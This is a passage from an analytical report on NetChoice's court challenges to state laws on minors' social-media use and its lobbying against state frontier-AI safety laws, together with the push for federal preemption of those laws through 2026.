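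Ohio's second argument, about parental authority, is that parents can't supervise an account they don't know exists, and that a child can move to a new app before the parents learn about the controls on the old one. After the appeals ruling, the state's new attorney general, Andy Wilson, said in *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) that parents, "not social media companies", should have a say in what children see.

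The state also describes the law as a regulation of contracts. In its appeal brief, the Ohio Attorney General (2025) argued that states have long limited children's ability to make contracts and that requiring consent regulates conduct, not speech. Facebook's terms, for example, give Meta a broad licence to use what a child posts and require the child to bring any lawsuit in California. Ohio would have a much easier case if the law regulated only those terms, but a child whose parent refuses also loses access to the site, so the law restricts speech as well.

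### *NetChoice v. Yost*

NetChoice sued Ohio on January 5, 2024, ten days before the law was due to take effect. Judge Algenon Marbley issued a temporary restraining order on January 8 and a preliminary injunction on February 12. Both sides then agreed to skip discovery and asked for judgment on the existing evidence, which saved time but later hurt NetChoice.

Marbley struck down the law on April 16, 2025, and permanently blocked it. He accepted that social media could harm children but called the law a "breathtakingly blunt instrument" for dealing with that harm. He reasoned that the state could not require children to bring a permission slip to enter a library just because some sections were unsuitable for them.

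On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed him 2-1. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why Ohio should win, which limits the ruling's reach.

Judge Eric Clay thought that the law restricted speech based on its content, partly because it exempted comments on news sites. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law passed. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio had stronger evidence of harm than California had in that case, and was not trying to keep particular ideas from children. He saw parental consent as a modest burden aimed at the actual problem of children accepting companies' terms and using their products without supervision.

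Judge Alice Batchelder thought NetChoice had failed *Moody*'s test for a facial challenge because it had not shown which services the law covered or how it affected each one. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Supreme Court had decided *Moody* before Marbley ruled, and when he asked the parties whether they needed more evidence, NetChoice said no.

Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors who use its members' sites. A plaintiff must ordinarily rely on its own rights, but courts sometimes let a business assert its customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. Clay thought the Ohio case was different because the companies profit from use that may hurt children, and a well-informed child might want the protection that NetChoice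 was trying to remove.

Whose rights the court considers also affects the facial challenge. A consent requirement burdens minors' right to read and post in much the same way on every covered site, but if the court considers only the companies' rights, the difference between feeds and private messages matters again, as it did in *Moody*.

Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He thought NetChoice's members were effective advocates for minors' speech precisely because they had a financial reason to want it, like the beer seller in *Craig*. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied, but thought the law failed it because parents only have to consent once, and after that a child can scroll all night without breaking the law. Ritz also asked how a company could tell that the person calling its toll-free number was the child's parent.

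On this point Ritz has the better argument. Clay replied that involving parents would itself reduce the danger, but he pointed to no evidence that a single consent form changes how parents supervise their children. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, also argues that the Sixth Circuit decided the case wrongly. Only one of the three judges held that Ohio's law satisfies the First Amendment, so the decision is a weak precedent for the constitutionality of such laws, though a stronger one against letting NetChoice assert minors' rights in court.

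NetChoice asked the court to rehear the case, calling the decision "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026). The court refused on August 5, as MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reported. Six days later, NetChoice asked the court to delay the ruling's effect while it sought Supreme Court review, in its *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026). It argued there was a "reasonable probability" the justices would take the case, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law*.

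The Sixth Circuit agreed on August 17. Its order, *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026), keeps the ruling on hold until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, provided NetChoice files its petition within 90 days of the final judgment. Paul Taske welcomed the order in a NetChoice statement, which said Ohio's law would make minors present a "government-mandated permission slip" to access lawful speech.

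On October 23, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) described a new filing that previewed the "upcoming petition", so NetChoice had not yet submitted the petition. The usual 90-day filing period, counted from the refusal to rehear the case, ended on November 3, although a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

### The pornography precedent

States often cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a June 2025 case in which the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to uphold a Texas age-verification law. The law requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors.

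Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no First Amendment right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them and enforce that by ordinary means, such as asking for proof of age. Adults do have a right to see most of the material, but he concluded that the age check burdens that right only incidentally, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdened adults' speech because of its content and should have to pass strict scrutiny.

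The first step is hard to apply to social media. A 15-year-old has a right to read most of what is on Reddit or YouTube, including news and political arguments, so a state can't justify an age check just by saying it keeps minors away from unprotected speech. Thomas's view that proving their age is a modest burden for adults may still help the states.

Courts disagree on how far to extend the decision. In Ohio, Clay cited it when rejecting the state's request for the most lenient form of review, but he still applied strict scrutiny. A federal judge in Virginia also applied strict scrutiny in February 2026. The Eleventh Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to Florida's law in November 2025. Florida defines the platforms it covers partly by features such as infinite scrolling, which makes it easier to argue that the law isn't about content.

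### Mississippi, Florida and Georgia

Mississippi requires platforms to verify ages and get parental consent for minors. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against several NetChoice members, but the Fifth Circuit lifted that order in July 2025 without explanation. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction.

On August 14, 2025, the Court refused to block the law, and no justice noted a dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was likely unconstitutional, but he voted to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favour at that stage. To win an emergency request, a plaintiff needs a good argument on the merits and must also show why it can't wait for the ordinary appeal.

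Kavanaugh's opinion helps NetChoice in later cases, and Ritz cited it in Ohio. But no other justice joined it, and it did not help users in Mississippi, where companies had to comply or risk penalties.

In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its law while the appeal continued. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that the law effectively stopped many minors from speaking online at all.

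The same court ruled against NetChoice in the Georgia case on October 15, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Kevin Newsom that Reason quotes at length. It held that NetChoice had not provided enough information for a facial challenge, not even a full list of its members that the law covers. Newsom, who had also written the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in the Florida moderation case, said his court had learned this lesson "the hard way". The court did not decide whether Georgia's age checks violate the First Amendment.

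The Eleventh Circuit also rejected NetChoice's other arguments. The trial judge had found Georgia's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague, but NetChoice had not made that claim in its complaint. The court held that Section 230 does not preempt Georgia's limits on using minors' personal data for advertising, because those limits regulate what the platform itself does.

### Other state cases

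NetChoice has done better elsewhere. It argued two appeals on the same day, defending its win in the Ohio case and challenging its loss in the Tennessee case, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Lobby Fights to Strike Down Ohio, Tennessee Laws* (2026) reported. It later won the Tennessee appeal. The table draws on the cases listed by Clay and colleagues and on more recent NetChoice announcements.

| Law | Main requirement | Ruling or status | Date |
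|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 689 | Age checks, and parental consent for minors | Permanent injunction | March 31, 2025 |
| Arkansas Act 900 | Revised version of Act 689, with added duties on product design | Preliminary injunction | After June 2025 |
| Louisiana Act 456 | Age checks, and parental consent under 16 | Permanent injunction | December 15, 2025 |
| Tennessee's Protecting Children from Social Media Act | Age checks, and parental consent for minors | Appeals court vacated the refusal to block the law | After August 17, 2026 |
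| Texas HB 18 | Filtering of harmful material for minors, among other duties | Appeals court upheld the injunction against the filtering rule | By August 2026 |
| Utah SB 194 | Age checks and restrictive default settings for minors | Preliminary injunction | September 2024 |
| Virginia SB 854 | One-hour daily default limit under 16 | Preliminary injunction; the state appealed | February 27, 2026 |
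| Nebraska LB 383 | Age checks and parental consent for minors | NetChoice sued | May 2026 |

The Tennessee ruling is a smaller win for NetChoice than the others because it did not block the law. It vacated an earlier refusal to do so, which reopens the request for an injunction.

### Warning labels as compelled speech

A warning label doesn't keep anyone off a platform, so NetChoice challenges these laws as compelled speech.

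In November 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that platforms show minors notices about social media's effects after an hour of use in a day or when they use it late at night. NetChoice has also sued Minnesota over a law requiring mental health warnings when people open social media. In November 2026, it sued New York over S4505, which requires warnings on platforms with features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. Foster calls such warnings "state-scripted" messages.

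States compare the warning labels to those on cigarettes. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can usually require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. A label also burdens users less than an age check, because an adult can read it and continue without showing identification.

Mental health warnings on social media are hard to defend as "uncontroversial". Scientists agree that smoking causes cancer, but the Surgeon General's own advisory on social media described a range of findings. A general statement that social media harms young people's mental health goes further than the evidence in the Ohio case. The Fifth Circuit made a similar distinction in the Texas pornography case in 2024, when it allowed the age checks but blocked the health warnings that Texas wanted websites to display. A label that only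 told users how long they had been online would be much easier to defend.

### Lobbying on children's safety

In Congress, NetChoice's main target has been the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91-3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

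NetChoice objects that companies would remove lawful speech to avoid disputes over what counts as reasonable care. A cautious lawyer, for example, might see a forum for people recovering from eating disorders as risky. Supporters reply that the bill concerns design, does not require age verification and lets minors search for whatever they want. Those protections help, but the line between design and content is unclear when the feature is an algorithm that recommends posts.

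NetChoice also campaigns against the App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill that would make app stores check ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps. Utah and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, and a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December in a case that CCIA brought. NetChoice's members have conflicting interests on this issue. Meta and Snap have supported age checks by app stores, which would move much of the work to Apple and Google. Google has opposed the state laws.

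NetChoice's own proposals leave more to parents, schools and the police. It promotes a package called the Digital Safety Shield for America, and generally favours online-safety lessons and more resources for child abuse investigations. In court it also points to the parental controls already available on phones and apps.

Child-safety groups such as Fairplay, which campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act, argue that voluntary tools have failed and that companies won't give up profitable features unless the law makes them. A study in Ohio's evidence estimated that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022. NetChoice can fairly reply that the ACLU and FIRE raise similar constitutional objections without making money from children's attention, and that a company's profit motive does not make a law constitutional.

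NetChoice has a weaker answer on research. It told the Sixth Circuit that nearly all the evidence of harm showed only correlation. Batchelder pointed out that, according to the Surgeon General, technology companies' failure to share data is one reason scientists know so little. The state has to prove its case under strict scrutiny, but NetChoice's members could provide much better evidence by opening their data to independent researchers.

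## Opposition to state AI laws and support for federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

NetChoice has opposed at least five state bills on frontier models since 2024, but it does not appear to have sued over any of them. Instead, it has asked governors to veto bills and Congress to pass a national law. The governors of New York, Connecticut and Illinois signed bills that NetChoice had asked them to veto. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

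### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

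In August 2024, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom and the free-market R Street Institute, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They objected mainly that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They argued that developers can't control what every user does, so the state should punish the people who do harm. But the bill's supporters wanted to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks, and prosecuting someone afterward would be too late. The bill also required only that developers take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

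The groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That was a fair description of the record in 2024, but a state that waits for such a case can act only after at least one disaster. In June 2025, an expert group that Newsom convened reported growing evidence of severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

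To support their point, the groups quoted a research summary that said language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat. That description does not fit the models of 2026. Developers keep training models to do things that earlier ones could not. Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Even a model that learns nothing after its release can be dangerous because of what it learned in training.

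The groups also thought the cost threshold was unclear. The bill measured training costs by the "average market prices of cloud compute", but large customers negotiate discounts, so the average is hard to know. This drafting problem was real but limited, because the bill let developers make a reasonable estimate and only models close to the $100 million line would have been in doubt.

Finally, the groups warned that compliance costs and uncertainty would drive investment out of California, as they believed regulation had done in Europe. They gave no estimate of the cost. Supporters replied that the bill applied only to a few very rich companies, which had already promised to test their models for safety.

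Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, and objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The joint letter did not include his objection that the bill left out smaller models. Meta, OpenAI, Representative Nancy Pelosi and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also opposed the bill, so there is little reason to credit NetChoice with the veto.

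### SB 53, the RAISE Act and children's chatbots

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits or specify which safety standards developers must meet.

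NetChoice's position on SB 53 is unclear. The legislature's September 2025 list of the bill's opponents includes CCIA and TechNet but not NetChoice. On September 29, the day Newsom signed the bill, NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) asked him to veto five other bills but did not mention SB 53.

One of the five was AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they met certain safety conditions. Lilly argued that the bill's list of harms was so vague that companies would withdraw children's products, including useful ones for education and mental health. He also objected to a condition that chatbots prioritise factual accuracy, because the state would then have to judge whether, for example, statements of religious belief were true.

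Newsom vetoed AB 1064 for a reason close to Lilly's, that its restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He also vetoed SB 7, on automated decisions at work, and SB 771, on platforms' liability for content that aids hate crimes. But he signed AB 56, on social media warning labels, and AB 1043, on age checks through app stores. NetChoice criticized both in *Gov. Newsom Slaps a Warning Label, New ID Checks on Free Speech*.

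NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. It had signed a joint letter against the bill in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, then asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), arguing that holding developers responsible for misuse was like blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds. But a carmaker can be liable for selling a car with faulty brakes. The analogy doesn't settle whether a model that helps someone build a weapon is more like a car whose driver speeds or one with faulty brakes.

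Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments added standardised criteria for published safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of an audit requirement to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but Dougherty reports that New York kept a one-time audit.

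### Safety plans as compelled speech

Hedger also told Hochul that the RAISE Act would compel speech by requiring developers to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm. NetChoice (2026) developed this argument in April 2026 testimony against Tennessee SB 2171, which would have required large AI developers and chatbot providers to publish safety plans, risk assessment summaries and the results of outside evaluations.

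The argument relies on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in pregnancy centres. The Supreme Court refused to extend *Zauderer*'s lenient rule for factual disclosures to statements that went beyond such disclosures. NetChoice contends that a safety plan also goes beyond them because a company has to explain how it "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk, a judgment on which experts disagree. Hedger had also cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that treated the duty to assess harm to children under California's design code as compelled speech.

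A state could answer that most of a safety plan is a factual account of what a company does, much like a chemical plant's emergency plan. The California case was also about exposing children to lawful content, while frontier AI laws mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. NetChoice's argument is therefore stronger against a duty to say how dangerous a model is than against a duty to disclose which tests the company ran. Many of these laws impose both duties, so a court might uphold one and block the other.

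NetChoice's economic argument in Tennessee was weaker. It warned that a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees, building AI tools for hospitals, would have to hire auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments. But by NetChoice's own description, those duties applied to "large frontier developers" and "large chatbot providers". NetChoice said the second definition would also cover a 40-employee tutoring company, which would be a good reason to narrow it.

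In March, NetChoice (2026) testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a much broader bill that covered frontier models, AI companions, hiring software and labels for AI-generated content. One clause restricted companions for minors if the companions put validating a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, and it raised the same problem as California's AB 1064. NetChoice cited *Moody* to argue that a state can no more control a chatbot's answers than a newspaper's articles. But *Moody* was about companies arranging other people's posts, and Justice Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when an AI model makes the choice.

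NetChoice also called much of SB 5 redundant, because Connecticut's consumer-protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to companies that use AI. This argument is persuasive for a business that lies about its chatbot or uses biased hiring software. It is less persuasive for the bill's frontier provisions, which include channels for employees to report catastrophic risks, because a law against deceptive advertising does not create such channels.

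The legislature then added restrictions on personalised feeds for minors and a Surgeon General's warning about social media. The warning must fill 75 percent of the screen for 30 seconds on a user's first visit each day. In its veto request, NetChoice (2026) noted that the Ninth Circuit had rejected a San Francisco warning about sugary drinks that covered only 20 percent of an advertisement. It also cited its permanent injunction in Ohio, which an appeals court overturned about six weeks later.

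Governor Ned Lamont worried about a patchwork of state laws when Connecticut considered an AI bill in 2025. He nevertheless signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

### Illinois and the missing auditors

Illinois SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with massive computing power. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. From 2028 they must also hire an outside auditor every year, which no other state requires.

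NetChoice objected that the standards and auditors for this work did not exist. In its May testimony, it also asked how anyone could judge whether a model posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and whether a 0.1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance would be reasonable. It suggested that Illinois first commission a study of whether such audits were possible, and require them only once the standards existed. In June, NetChoice suggested that Governor JB Pritzker strike out only the audit section if he didn't want to veto the whole bill.

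CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the audits, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. The House passed SB 315 unanimously, the Senate passed it with five votes against, and Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

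The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the audit objection "weak" because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement itself gives people a reason to develop the missing standards. The audit checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can check that test records exist and predate the release, without deciding how much risk is reasonable.

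That answers much, but not all, of NetChoice's complaint. An auditor can't verify a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU centre cites as an example of vague language in existing frameworks. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which may not exist by 2028. The state could reduce the problem by publishing guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, as the NYU centre recommends. NetChoice had a good argument for a transition period and clearer instructions, but a much weaker one for a veto.

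NetChoice's warnings about start-ups do not apply to this bill, which covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalties are also small for companies of that size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of any covered company's revenue.

Some safety advocates have the opposite concern. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. An audit of whether the framework was good enough would address this, but it would require agreed safety standards, which NetChoice says do not exist.

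### Colorado, deepfakes and the absence of lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It was not aimed at frontier models. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a NetChoice member, sued over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

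In its July comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NetChoice (2026) supported one of xAI's main arguments against Colorado's AI act. The act prohibited discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI argued that, with this exemption, Colorado was imposing its own view of which preferences were acceptable. NetChoice called the act Colorado's "previous AI law", which suggests that the state had replaced it by then.

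NetChoice has also stayed out of the main litigation over election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California deepfake laws in a case brought by the satirical site Babylon Bee, X and others. One law required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes, and the judge held that Section 230 preempted it, a ruling that helps NetChoice's members. The other restricted their distribution, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

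NetChoice's November 2026 case list appears to contain no challenge to a frontier AI law. In AI cases, it has mostly filed amicus briefs, such as the one supporting Anthropic. It could still sue. The Illinois audits have not begun, and some of Connecticut's provisions take effect only in 2028. But NetChoice would need at least one member that the law covers, and OpenAI would be an awkward choice in Illinois because it endorsed the bill. Courts have repeatedly faulted NetChoice for presenting too little evidence about its members' services, and a challenge to a safety-plan law might require AI companies to reveal how they make safety decisions.

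### The argument over a national rule

NetChoice wants Congress to stop states from passing these laws. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. NetChoice praised the proposal, saying that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that this "massive patchwork" would help China. On July 1, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

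There is a reasonable case for one national rule. Companies usually offer the same model in every state, so one state's law can change the product for people elsewhere who had no say in that law. State laws also use different definitions. NetChoice told Connecticut that a developer might have to follow one state's rules on frontier models, another's on discrimination and a third's on watermarks, and that small companies can't afford lawyers for all of them. CCIA has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. But Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

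Most bills never pass, so the number introduced overstates the problem. CCIA counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. NetChoice says that many state requirements "directly conflict", but its Connecticut testimony lists laws that differ without identifying two that a company could not obey at once. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar, and a developer could probably meet most of their requirements with a single framework.

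Opponents of the moratorium mainly objected that it would remove state protections without replacing them. California House Democrats warned that it would undo state laws, such as those on the use of AI to communicate with patients. When Republicans tried to revive the idea in a defence bill, the California Attorney General published a letter arguing that it would undermine the federal system. Many supporters of preemption have since accepted part of this criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without creating a national framework.

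NetChoice says it wants federal legislation. When it endorsed the moratorium, Hedger said Congress should "ultimately" pass an AI law based on a House task force's report. But the ten-year moratorium would have blocked state rules immediately, even if Congress never agreed on its own. Blocking state rules before federal ones exist matters a great deal to critics who worry about catastrophic risks, because ten years is a very long time in AI development.

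### The executive order and the FTC

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. NetChoice praised the order and used it in its lobbying. In April 2026, it warned Tennessee that SB 2171 was the type of law the order targeted and that the state might have to defend the law against the Justice Department.

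The order also required the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. Under the theory behind this, a company that alters a true answer to comply with a state law deceives its customers, which the FTC Act prohibits. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026.

NetChoice supported the aim but doubted that the theory would work. The relevant part of the FTC Act does not mention preemption, and a policy statement does not bind courts. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. NetChoice also pointed out that the Justice Department had relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments in Colorado, not on preemption. A company that trusted the FTC's statement and ignored a state law could have no defence. The analysis is convincing, and it makes NetChoice's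 April warning to Tennessee look less serious.

The comments also asked the FTC to limit the draft policy's effect on AI companies. Under the draft, a chatbot marketed as accurate might seem deceptive if its maker had trained it to refuse certain questions. NetChoice wanted a safe harbour for good-faith safety measures, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks, and another for companies obeying a state law. It also asked the FTC to place the duty to inform consumers on the business that offers a product to the public, since the developer of the underlying model may not know the product exists.

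### Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". NetChoice also applauded this request, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been among those affected. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

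NetChoice called the draft "a great start" but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules. In Illinois, it had objected partly to timing and missing standards, but it also wants lighter duties from the federal government. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn existing protections into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

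The White House also offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people, in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preemption would last three years. NetChoice wants preemption but has spent years fighting the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. The R Street Institute, which had joined NetChoice in opposing SB 1047, urged companies to reject the trade as "a bad deal".

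By late June the talks were in difficulty. Children's safety groups disliked preempting state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how far to go, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The House then passed the KIDS Act, a package of 14 online-safety bills that also covers AI chatbot developers. NetChoice opposed it as unconstitutional. The package left out preemption of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Preemption was the part of the proposed trade that NetChoice wanted.

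Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The original version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress passed that version, Illinois could probably still require annual audits.
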